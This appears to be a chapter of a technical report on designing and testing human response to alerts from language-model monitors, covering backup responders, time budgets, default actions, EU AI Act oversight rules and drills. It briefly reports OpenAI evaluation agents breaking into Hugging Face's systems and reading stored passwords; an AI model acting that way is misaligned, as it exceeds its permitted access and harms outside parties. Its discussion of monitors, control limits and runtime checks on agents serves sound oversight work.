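A lone responder may be asleep, busy or wrong. The software can call a backup if the first responder doesn't answer in time, call several people at once, or require two people to agree before anyone acts. It can also take a default action by itself if no one answers within the time limit.

These remedies protect against different mistakes. Suppose a responder leaves 5% of all alerts unanswered, wrongly dismisses another 5% of the real ones, and acts on 10% of the false ones. If a second responder is equally reliable and the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

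| Arrangement | Real events missed | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One responder | 10% | 10% |
| Backup called if the first doesn't answer | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Both called, and either may act | 1% | 19% |
| Both called, and both must agree | 19% | 1% |
| One responder, with a default action if there is no answer | 5% | 15% |

The software calls the second responder only when the first doesn't answer, so the backup can't catch a first responder's misjudgment. If the first responder mistakes smoke for steam and dismisses the alert, the software never calls the second. To catch that mistake, someone else would have to review dismissed alerts too, which takes time, so a site might do this only for the most serious kinds of alert.

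Requiring two people to agree almost doubles the misses, but it can still be right for an action that does great harm when taken by mistake. For example, a school could let any one person lock the doors but require two to agree before it asks for armed police.

### A five-minute time budget

Suppose a warehouse fire can be put out with an extinguisher during its first five minutes. The software samples a frame every ten seconds, alerts the first responder after three YES answers in a row, and calls a backup if the first responder has not answered within two minutes.

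| Step | Seconds | Time since the fire became visible |
|---|---|---|
| Third consecutive detection | 30 | 0:30 |
| Processing by the model | 15 | 0:45 |
| Delivery to the first responder | 10 | 0:55 |
| Waiting for the first responder | 120 | 2:55 |
| Left for the second responder to answer, decide and act | 125 | 5:00 |

Delivering the second message takes 10 of the 125 seconds. If the backup then answers after a minute and studies the picture for 20 seconds, 35 seconds remain. That is enough to stop a conveyor belt from a control panel but probably not to run to the fire. If the backup took the full two minutes that the first responder was allowed, no time would remain.

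A designer should therefore start from the end of the budget. If B is the whole budget, d the time until the first alert arrives, and r the time the backup needs from call to completed action, the longest acceptable wait w for the first responder is:

w = B − d − r

With B = 300 seconds, d = 55 and r = 150, the software has to call the backup after 95 seconds. If r is more than 245 seconds, a timed backup can't work, and the site has to call both people at once or choose a faster action.

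A shorter wait before calling the backup disturbs that person more often. In the Dutch newborn unit that Joshi and colleagues studied, nurses who reached the room within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds. With a one-minute limit on arrival, the system would have called a colleague in a large share of even these prompt cases. Some unnecessary calls are acceptable in an emergency if both people are free. But a backup who gets such calls all day may start to assume that the first responder is already handling the alert.

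Acknowledgement can also cancel the call to the backup too early. A guard might tap "accept" at 1:30, walk towards the camera and find the way blocked, and nobody else would learn of the fire before time ran out. The software needs another deadline for the decision itself, so that it calls the backup if the guard has accepted the alert but reported nothing by, say, 2:30.

All these times are measured from the moment the fire became visible. A fire that began behind a stack of pallets may have been burning for several minutes before that, so the time available can be shorter than planned. It makes sense to leave some of the planned time unused.

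### Failures with a shared cause

If two responders each miss 10% of real events independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. People who work together are rarely that independent. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β (beta) of each person's failures has a cause that affects everyone at once. If p is the share of events each person misses, the share that both miss is approximately:

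P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10% and β = 0.2, this gives 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. A fifth of the failures have a shared cause, and they account for three quarters of the events that both people miss. The same model can be extended to three people:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missed by both of two people | Missed by all of three people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
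| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |

At β = 0.2, adding a third responder lowers misses only from 2.6% to 2.1%, and adding more cannot bring them below 2%. Halving β while keeping two responders lowers misses from 2.6% to 1.8%. A site with two responders will therefore usually gain more by making them less likely to fail for the same reason than by adding a third.

The model's summary can mislead both responders in the same way, for example by describing battery smoke as "steam from a cleaning machine". To reduce this risk, the software can show the second responder the camera frames before the summary, and hide the first responder's verdict until the second has given one.

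Two responders who view an alert in the same phone app can both miss the smoke if the app shrinks the picture too much. A shared network can fail for both people at once, so one of them should be reachable by another route, such as a landline or a different mobile provider. People who live in the same time zone also usually sleep at the same hours. A company with offices on two continents can avoid this by choosing a responder from each, but a shop run by a married couple can't.

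The monitor is also a shared cause of failure, because no responder hears about an event it misses. If it detects 90% of fires and a single responder handles 90% of the alerts correctly, people respond correctly to 81% of fires. Adding a second responder with β = 0.2 raises this to about 88%. Even perfect responders could not raise it above 90%, so after the second responder, improving detection is more promising than adding more people.

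### When each person leaves it to the others

The beta-factor model doesn't account for people behaving differently because they know others have been called. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom, during which another participant seemed to have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% sought help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

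If those listeners had been real and had decided independently, the chance that at least one of them sought help would have been 1 − 0.38² = 86% with two people and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% with five. Both are nearly the same as the 85% for one person alone, so adding people would not have helped. If two people had each still felt fully responsible, the chance would have been 98%.

The students were strangers with no assigned role, and they could not see what anyone else was doing. An engineer on call knows that answering alerts is part of the job, so the loss should be smaller in a well-run team. But a message sent to a group chat of ten colleagues recreates much of the students' situation.

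A timed backup largely avoids the problem, because only one person is responsible at any moment. If there isn't time for that, the software can call two people and still name one as the owner of the alert. Everyone should be able to see whether the owner has accepted it. Once the owner accepts, the software can release the other person for the next alert. Otherwise both people spend time on every alert, and having two responders no longer shortens the queue.

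Extra recipients can also cause an unneeded response. At Kenwood High School, a principal who had no decision to make restarted the response to a cancelled alert.

### The review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker without informing the police. Several people had reviewed the account, but published reports suggest that nobody reported it for a reason other than diffusion of responsibility.

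O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the review in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

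According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it. Fortune (2026) summarises the same report but attributes the decision not to alert the authorities to the group of staff who debated the matter.

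That question is now before the courts. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes thirty complaints filed by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part and says the head of that team was not involved. British Columbia has also sued, claiming that OpenAI ignored its reviewers' advice (Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). None of these claims has been tested at trial.

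More documents may settle some of this, but the province's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting them. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review an order to produce information about its policies and the attacker's interactions with its software.

Diffusion of responsibility would lead people to stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. If the Journal's report is right, some of the reviewers did speak, but their recommendation failed at the next step. A dozen reviewers add little protection against a missed threat if one manager can stop a referral. A referral then effectively requires both the reviewers and the manager to agree, which is the arrangement with the most misses in the table of remedies.

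If OpenAI's explanation is right, the threshold for referral decided the outcome. Reviewers who apply the same criterion to the same conversations will tend to reach the same answer, so a flawed criterion can lead them all to the same mistake. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made the criterion more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria. This supports OpenAI's explanation, though the company made that assessment when it already knew about the shooting.

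Neither a time limit nor a backup would have made much difference, since eight months passed between the review and the attack. OpenAI had a later chance to notice the danger when the attacker opened a second account, but the system for detecting returning users did not catch it. O'Leary writes that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. A lower threshold also harms people who wrote something violent but would never have acted on it, because it sends police to them. Judging where the threshold should have been requires knowing how many similar conversations the reviewers saw and how many of those users were dangerous.

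Under either account, letting reviewers who disagree with a refusal take the case to someone outside the chain of command would help. That person would read the conversations before hearing the company's view. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, according to O'Leary. How much this helps depends on whether the experts can start a referral or only advise on one.

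### When software may act without an answer

A default action is useful when waiting is likely to do more harm than acting without a person's approval. A responder deciding whether to stop an operation makes the same comparison, but the designer of a default action has to estimate the probability and the harms in advance, for an alert that nobody has examined.

Pausing a computation is often a good default. If the software saves its state first, a false alert wastes some computing time and inconveniences a few researchers, and staff can resume the work afterwards. But this depends on what the computation does. Pausing a program that routes ambulances could be worse than the problem that caused the alert, and pausing one in the middle of a bank transfer may leave two records that disagree.

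Sending armed police is a bad default because it can get an innocent person killed. Very few of Baltimore County's alerts required the police, so software that called them after every unanswered alert would nearly always have been wrong. Passing unanswered alerts to a staffed control room would be much safer.

Stopping a medical treatment can be dangerous whether or not the alert is real. A patient can usually do without a vitamin infusion for ten minutes, but a drug that keeps up a failing patient's blood pressure may be needed continuously. The default action has to depend on the drug, and in many cases it should only be a louder alarm and a call to another nurse.

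Even a simple action can be safe for one event and dangerous for another. Unlocking every door helps people escape a fire but could let an attacker in. A machine that holds a load in the air may be safer running than switched off, so "stop everything" is a poor general rule. A system that watches for several kinds of event may need a different default for each.

The number of unwanted default actions depends on how many false alerts the monitor raises and what share of them go unanswered. If the monitor on 100 cameras raises 86 false alerts a day and the responder fails to notice 14.5% of them, as in the earlier examples, about 12 or 13 will trigger the default action every day. With a second responder and β = 0.2, roughly 4.2% would go unanswered, or almost four a day. Few sites would accept four unnecessary shutdowns a day, and staff would soon find a way to switch the default action off.

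Software can also start with a mild action and take more forceful ones as time runs out. For a suspicious program, it might cut the network connection after one minute without an answer, save the program's state after two and stop the program after four. For a possible fire, it could sound a local horn and stop the conveyor belts, then call a monitoring centre. The last action has to begin early enough to finish within the time limit. If the limit is five minutes and a safe shutdown takes 40 seconds, the shutdown must start by four minutes and 20 seconds, and every person in the chain has to answer before then.

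An attacker who knows about a default can try to trigger it. Someone who wants to stop a factory could hold a picture of flames in front of a camera at three in the morning. A default that requires a second signal, such as one from a heat sensor, is harder to abuse, but it will also miss more real fires.

### OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted a rule for its internal monitoring. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

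The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June 2026, on-call staff traced an alert about a port sweep to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. If the alert had been severe enough to page them, the new rule would have required a pause even though they had found the source, because the activity was real and they could hardly have called the alert a false positive. A port sweep might not have been that severe.

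This could have saved hours after the alert of 19 July. If notification had taken the full 30 minutes and the investigation another 30, the pause would have been due an hour and 40 minutes before the agents were reading stored passwords, and more than four hours before staff began stopping the evaluations. An attack that takes minutes would still finish well before the hour was up.

The rule to pause evaluations when staff can't resolve an alert works only if someone responds to the alert. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was still working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short period. It was also developing tools to find and stop all evaluations of a given type. Without them, staff might take hours to find everything they had decided to pause.

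The rule suits OpenAI because most of its evaluations can wait. A hospital could not adopt it unchanged, because "pause unless you can prove the alert is false" would interrupt treatment whenever a nurse was unsure.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these arrangements a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. The text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

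The article requires a way to stop the system, but it sets no time limit for a human response and no default action if nobody responds. A monitor with a stop button could satisfy that part of the text even if its operator were asleep. The developer still has to work out what a safe state is, which is the hardest part of designing a default action.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to a camera monitor that looks only for smoke, because it does not identify people.

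Requiring two people to confirm a match makes sense because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and a fifth of those errors have a shared cause, both will confirm about 2.6% of false matches. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and a fifth of those errors have a shared cause, at least one checker will reject about 17% of true matches.

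Requiring the two people to check "separately" should reduce shared errors, but it doesn't remove them if both look at the same blurred picture beside the same match score. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A police force or company that wants more independence has to arrange it itself.

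The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm, but they can also be urgent, and a border post may have only one trained officer at night.

Article 14 also requires providers, which develop AI systems, to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out a gap in how the Act divides this work. The provider has to make people aware of the bias, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to assign oversight to competent people. But the bias also depends on motivation, organisation and circumstances that the deployer controls. For example, the deployer decides whether one guard handles 20 alerts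 a night or 200.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private system installed in 2027 and left largely unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

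### Working without the monitor

When the monitor fails, people have to do its work or stop the activity that required monitoring. Many organisations mention "switching to manual" in their procedures, but far fewer know how many people this takes and how soon they can start.

In the warehouse, a guard can't reliably watch the 100 cameras instead. Participants in Donald and colleagues' study noticed only half of the target behaviours in a single video prepared for the test. Patrols detect fires more reliably, but they are slow. If a round of the building takes 30 minutes, a lone guard will reach a new fire after 15 minutes on average. To pass every point at least once every five minutes, the site would need six guards spaced evenly along the route, and a guard who reached a fire five minutes after it started would have no time left to act.

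If the site can't find six guards, it can reduce the danger. It might stop charging forklift batteries, forbid welding and move flammable goods away from machines until the monitor is back. Conventional smoke detectors should keep working throughout, so they need their own power and must not depend on the language model to pass on their alarms.

The switch also takes time. If the monitor sends a heartbeat every minute and the software raises an alarm only after three are missed, the warehouse goes unwatched for about three minutes before anyone knows. The guards then need to reach their posts. A written plan should name the person who can declare the monitor unfit for use, including when it is still running but its answers no longer make sense. That person needs permission to act without first finding an engineer who can explain the fault.

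Skills fade when people rarely use them. A control-room operator who has worked for three years with alerts sorted by a language model may never have seen the unsorted list. New staff may not know which readings are normal at night, because the monitor has always flagged the unusual ones. If the monitor is lost, operators could perform worse in the first hours than staff did before the site bought it. Regular shifts with the monitor switched off, at a quiet time and with extra staff present, would maintain the skill and let the site measure how long operators take to adjust.

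After a repair, the monitor can run for a time without sending alerts to responders, while guards continue their patrols and compare its output with what they find. This costs some extra wages, but the monitor may still have the same fault, so the guards should not stop patrolling just because it has restarted.

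## Testing and assuring the whole chain

A site that relies on a monitor needs evidence that the whole chain works, from the event to the person's action. The claim to test is that a capable person responds to a stated kind of event within the time budget, with a stated probability. For the warehouse, the claim might be: "When smoke appears in the loading bay, by day or night, a trained person starts to fight the fire within five minutes in at least 90% of cases."

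A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A small one for the warehouse could split the claim into five sub-claims. The probabilities here are invented:

| Sub-claim | Probability | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| A working camera shows the smoke, and the software samples it | 0.95 | Staged smoke in many parts of the bay |
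| The model recognises the smoke | 0.90 | Recorded fires that the developers never used |
| Triage passes the alert on | 0.90 | Recorded and planted events |
| The alert reaches the responder | 0.99 | Test messages at all hours, some with the main network off |
| The responder judges it correctly and acts in time | 0.90 | Planted events and unannounced drills |

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

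Each step looks acceptable on its own, but the chain fails for about 31 fires in 100. To reach 90% overall, each of the five steps would have to work about 98% of the time. The table also shows where to spend money, since perfect delivery would add less than one percentage point to the overall success rate, while raising recognition from 0.90 to 0.95 would add almost four.

A safety case should also specify what happens when a sub-claim stops being true. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system should get more freedom only when each part of its assurance has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named owner for escalation. For alert delivery, the signal could be the share of test messages that guards acknowledge within a minute. If that share fell below 95%, the night supervisor would switch to phone calls. Naming an owner is useful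 because a sub-claim that nobody owns is easy to forget. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether this approach makes a site safer.

### When the probabilities can be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one describes the events that passed all the earlier steps. The 0.99 for delivery must be the share of messages sent during a fire that arrive. If the site measured it on quiet days, and fires often burn through the network cable, the true figure might be 0.70. The chain would then work for 48% of fires.

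Dependence between steps can also make the product too low. Thin smoke is hard for both the model and the guard, so the fires that reach the guard tend to be the easier ones. If the site knows only how often each step fails across the same set of fires, it can still calculate limits on how often the whole chain works. The chain works for 64% of fires if no two failures affect the same fire, because the failures then add up to 36%, and for 90% if the failures overlap as much as possible.

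Testing each step separately can also hide that the whole chain is too slow. Suppose every fire needs a response within five minutes. The model recognises half of all fires after 30 seconds and the other half after three minutes, and the guard always takes two and a half minutes to respond. Each step takes less than five minutes, but half of the fires get a response after five and a half. Testers therefore have to time some events from start to finish with one clock.

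If a third of fires start at night, an overall figure of 69% could also be an average of 80% by day and 47% at night. A site with one guard on the night shift needs both numbers.

### How much credit an operator's response gets

Process engineers, who design protection for chemical plants and refineries, have long had to quantify the reliability of the person who answers an alarm. They use the risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the probability that a protection fails. A protection that fails one time in ten has a factor of 10. The warehouse chain, which fails 31% of the time, has a factor of about 3.

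An alarm that depends on a human response can usually be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, a plant that claims more must treat the alarm and its operator together as a safety instrumented system. Such systems fall under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic protection, which sets much stricter requirements for design and testing.

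In an older technical document, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It considers one in a hundred the best achievable rate, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some engineers give the operator no credit, while others claim a risk reduction factor of more than ten.

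These figures are planning conventions that assume better conditions than most people responding to a language-model monitor have. For safety-related alarms, HSE cites industry guidance that each should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The alarm should stay on view while it is active, and the plant should verify the operator's workload. A guard who gets a differently worded phone message each time works under worse conditions. I would be wary of any site that claims more than a factor of ten for such a guard.

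A second alarm doesn't add as much risk reduction as the first if both depend on the same person. ISA (2016), a professional body for automation engineers, discusses a plant that claimed a tenfold risk reduction for automatic control and another tenfold for an alarm in the same control system. It suggests a combined limit of 100 for the two, partly because of the human involved. Two alarms that go to the same guard justify a far smaller claim, because both fail if the guard is asleep.

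### Replaying recorded events

Replay needs the fewest resources of any test and usually comes first. Testers play recordings of past fires or attacks into the software and check whether it raises an alert in time. They can compare two models directly by running the same recordings through both. The recordings should run at their original speed, with the original gaps and dropped frames, or a slow model will look faster than it is.

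Replaying recorded data can't test the camera's position or the responder. It also can't show what would have happened after an alert, since an attacker in a recording doesn't change plans when someone cuts the connection. The designers may also have tuned the system on the events they replay, which is a concern with OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in.

Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that such tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. A monitor that recognises 200 recorded warehouse fires may still miss a burning battery if all 200 were cardboard fires.

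They also recommend recording what the model produced before any other software acts on it. In a study they summarise, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, and a separate program checked each plan and sent back the errors. Of 100 first plans, 40 were valid, and 88 were valid after the corrections. A tester who saw only the final plans would have thought the model far better at planning than it was, and might have removed the checking program.

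How testers mark the answers matters just as much. In the same study, GPT-4 also judged 100 plans, of which 55 were valid. It accepted 54 of the valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so a tester who trusted it would have reported that 92% were valid instead of 55%. Newer models may judge better, but people should still mark at least a sample of the results.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a monitor detects every fire in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses a share p of fires, the probability that it detects n independent fires in a row is:

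(1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 1% of fires has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of catching all 300 fires in a test. A monitor with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance, so 300 fires without a miss are enough to claim a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence. For any other small miss rate p, the number of fires needed is about 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Events needed with no miss | Events needed with one miss |
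|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | about 47 |
| 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

The tester has to choose the number of events beforehand. Someone who restarts the count after every miss will eventually get 300 events in a row without a miss, even from a poor monitor. If the developers change the software after a miss, they need 300 new events, because the change may help only with the fire the monitor missed.

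The events also have to be independent. If testers cut 300 clips from 30 fires, and the model does equally well or badly on all clips from the same fire, they have effectively tested only 30 fires and can rule out only miss rates of 10% or more. A theoretical limit such as Wang's doesn't solve this problem, because it rules out nothing when events are rare.

Staging 300 fires for a guard to run to is impractical, because at one a week it would take almost six years. A realistic plan tests the software on hundreds of recordings and the people in a few dozen drills. Thirty drills without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is under 10%, which is about the rate process engineers assume for an operator.

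### Running silently beside the existing system

Next, the monitor can run on live data without alerting anyone, as it might after a repair, while staff compare its log with what guards and conventional detectors find. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends that tests in industrial plants start on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then take place in production. The silent run fits at the start of that last stage.

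Running the monitor silently on site is the best way to count false alerts, because the live data include the site's own steam, lamps and reflections. If the monitor raises no false alerts in 30 days, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below one every ten days. Silent running also reveals outages and delays under normal load.

It is much weaker on misses. A month may contain no fire at all, and if it does contain one that neither the guards nor the monitor noticed, no one will know to count it. When events are common enough, the overlap between the two systems gives an estimate. Suppose the existing system found 20 small incidents, the monitor found 27, and 18 of these were the same. The monitor found 90% of the incidents that the other system knew about. If the two fail independently, the total is about:

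20 × 27 ÷ 18 = 30

Together they found 29 incidents, so they probably missed one. But both may miss the same difficult incidents, such as those behind a stack of pallets, and in that case they missed more than one.

Silent running also can't show how people will respond to alerts, because guards who have never received them haven't had the chance to grow tired of them or to trust them too much.

### Planting events among the real ones

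Planted events test people and software together. Airports have used them for years to test baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the button to flag a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it.

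*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million planted images. It compared these with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items past the screeners. Results on the planted images predicted results in the covert tests. An earlier study cited in the paper had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. The larger study still does not establish whether a screener who finds 90% of planted bombs would find 90% of real ones.

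It takes many planted events to judge one person. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. When a score can affect someone's job, they cite advice to aim for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The formula they tested predicts reliability for a test k times as long:

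new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.7, reaching 0.9 takes k = 3.9, or about 390 images. A guard who gets one planted fire a day would need over a year to see that many. A whole team accumulates results much faster, so planted events are better for checking a site than for ranking its guards.

Planted events can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene in 34% of the planted images they studied, and in 65% of those with threats among loose items in a tray. Some objects seemed to float or to pass through the heel of a shoe. If screeners learn to spot such flaws, the test measures that skill instead of their ability to detect real threats.

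Testing a camera monitor presents the same difficulty. Pasting smoke onto the live picture keeps today's lighting, but the smoke may have odd edges. A complete recorded clip looks natural but shows the bay as it was last month, with the forklift in the wrong place.

A planted event, unlike a routine test message, isn't labelled as a test until the responder has made a decision. The software must then reveal that it was a test before anyone calls the fire brigade, and must withdraw the event immediately if a real alert arrives. I wouldn't plant gun alerts in a school's detection system, because Kenwood showed how badly people can lose track of a cancelled alert.

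*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report written for the Australian government, recommends something similar for people who approve AI agents' actions. It suggests inserting known errors and near misses from the past among the requests for approval. For past cases, reviewers first work out the right answer with plenty of time. The organisation then checks how often people find it under their normal workload. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 errors when they have all afternoon but 13 of 20 during a busy shift, more training probably won't fix the problem.

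Reid and colleagues recommend tracking this detection rate alongside the length of the queue and the time spent on each decision. When the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, they recommend that the system slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Their report doesn't measure how well these recommendations work.

### Unannounced drills

A drill tests the whole chain, from the camera to the extinguisher. Someone releases theatrical smoke in the loading bay at three in the morning. A timer starts when the smoke becomes visible and stops when the guard arrives with the right equipment. The guard doesn't know when the drill will happen, because a person who expects a drill will keep the phone close.

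The airport's covert tests are of this kind, and they show how hard it is to run realistic tests in large numbers. There were about a thousand planted images for every covert test. The 474 screeners in the comparison had an average of two or three covert tests each, far too few to judge any one screener's performance.

The warehouse has the same shortage. If it holds 30 drills and only ten are at night, the failure rate at night could still be as high as 26% even if all ten succeed. If managers worry most about the night shift, they should hold most of the drills then and report night and day results separately.

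Drills should also include failures, because a chain that has only been run with every part working hasn't been tested much. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately making components unavailable, delaying responses and sending contradictory results. For the warehouse, the organiser could switch off the guard's phone and check whether the backup gets a call in time.

Some events, such as an indoor lithium battery fire, are too dangerous to stage just to test whether a guard responds. Theatrical smoke may look quite different from battery smoke. Drills also take people away from their work and can hide a real event, so a second person has to watch for real fires during the drill and have the power to stop it. The fire brigade should know about the drill beforehand.

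### Drift and changes to the model or prompt

Test results go out of date when the monitored site changes, even if the model stays the same. A warehouse may install brighter lamps, move its shelves or start charging a new type of forklift. CISA and its partners call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift, and warn that changes to a production process can cause it.

Real fires are too rare to reveal drift, but planted events can reveal it. If software plants one event a day on each of 100 cameras and recall drops from 95% to 80%, the daily misses rise from about five to about twenty, which is easy to notice. The planted smoke has to appear in the current picture, because old clips filmed under the old lamps would keep giving good results even if the monitor had started missing smoke in live pictures.

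The site should repeat the replay tests after any change of model or prompt, even one that looks like an improvement. Even a small change in the prompt's wording can matter, as it did for LLaVA-1.5. If an outside company hosts the model, the site should stay on a fixed version where it can and ask the company for notice before any change.

Testers can compare two versions on the same events and look only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the new version misses 12 fires that the old one detected and detects three that the old one missed. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. The site should keep the old version or find out what the 12 fires have in common. Running each event several times is also worthwhile, since many language models give varying answers to the same input.

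Not every change needs a new set of drills. A new prompt affects recognition and triage but not the phone network, so earlier tests of the network remain valid. If the new version writes longer messages or sends twice as many, however, the responder's task has also changed and needs to be tested again.

### Keeping a conventional alarm in parallel

All this testing is expensive, and a site can reduce how much it has to prove by relying less on the model. The simplest way is to keep a conventional smoke or heat detector that works by itself. Suppose it raises the alarm in time for 80% of fires. The monitor's first four steps succeed for 76%. If the two fail independently, the guard hears about:

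1 − 0.24 × 0.20 ≈ 95% of fires

With a guard who responds correctly 90% of the time, the whole chain works for 86% of fires instead of 69%. If the detector also starts sprinklers that put out the fire, the figure rises to 94%, because those fires no longer depend on the guard.

These gains shrink if the alarms share a weakness. HSE recommends using different technology for separate protective systems and considering shared power supplies, wiring and maintenance. A heat detector and a camera are less likely to share a weakness than two cameras that use the same language model.

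A second alarm adds its own false alerts. Letting the language model filter them would remove the benefit of a second alarm, because one mistake by the model could then disable both.

### Fixed rules on what the model may suppress

If the model filters some alerts, ordinary software can limit which ones. Canale's policy-limited pipeline, for example, sent severe signals straight to an analyst. Suppose fixed rules send 80% of real alerts directly to a person, and the model wrongly closes 10% of the rest. The site then loses 2% of real alerts, compared with 10% if the model handled them all. With these rules, the site needs to know much less about the model, but it has to be sure that the rules cover the right alerts.

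Time limits on hiding alerts also help. HSE warns that plants which suppress alarms need controls to ensure the alarms return when they are relevant again. A model might be allowed to hide a smoke alert for five minutes while a cleaning machine is running, after which the alert would return automatically, even if the model still classified it as harmless. Software could also withdraw the model's permission to close alerts if the model suddenly closes far more than usual.

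Samani and Atkeson describe this as limiting the model's latitude, the range of choices it may make. Such a limit works only if something other than the model enforces it. If the prompt tells the model never to close a heat alarm, the model may still close one someday. It is much safer to build the program so that the model has no way to close a heat alarm.

### Checking the order of events

Runtime verification uses a separate program to compare what a system does with formal rules while it is running. For the warehouse, a rule could use the earlier calculation that the backup needs a call within 95 seconds:

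always (alert sent → within 95 seconds (responder has decided or software has called the backup))

If the software sends an alert at 14:05:20, one of the two things must happen by 14:06:55. If neither does, the checking program reports a violation or calls the backup itself. The program needs its own clock, because a call that nobody makes leaves no entry in the log. It doesn't have to recognize smoke, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a language model.

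*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In one example, an agent responds to a computer incident by gathering information, saving a restore point, making a repair and sending a report. One checker allows the repair only if it has been approved and there is a recent restore point. The approval has to come from a trusted source, so the model's statement that someone has approved the repair doesn't count. Another checker inspects the report's contents and destination.

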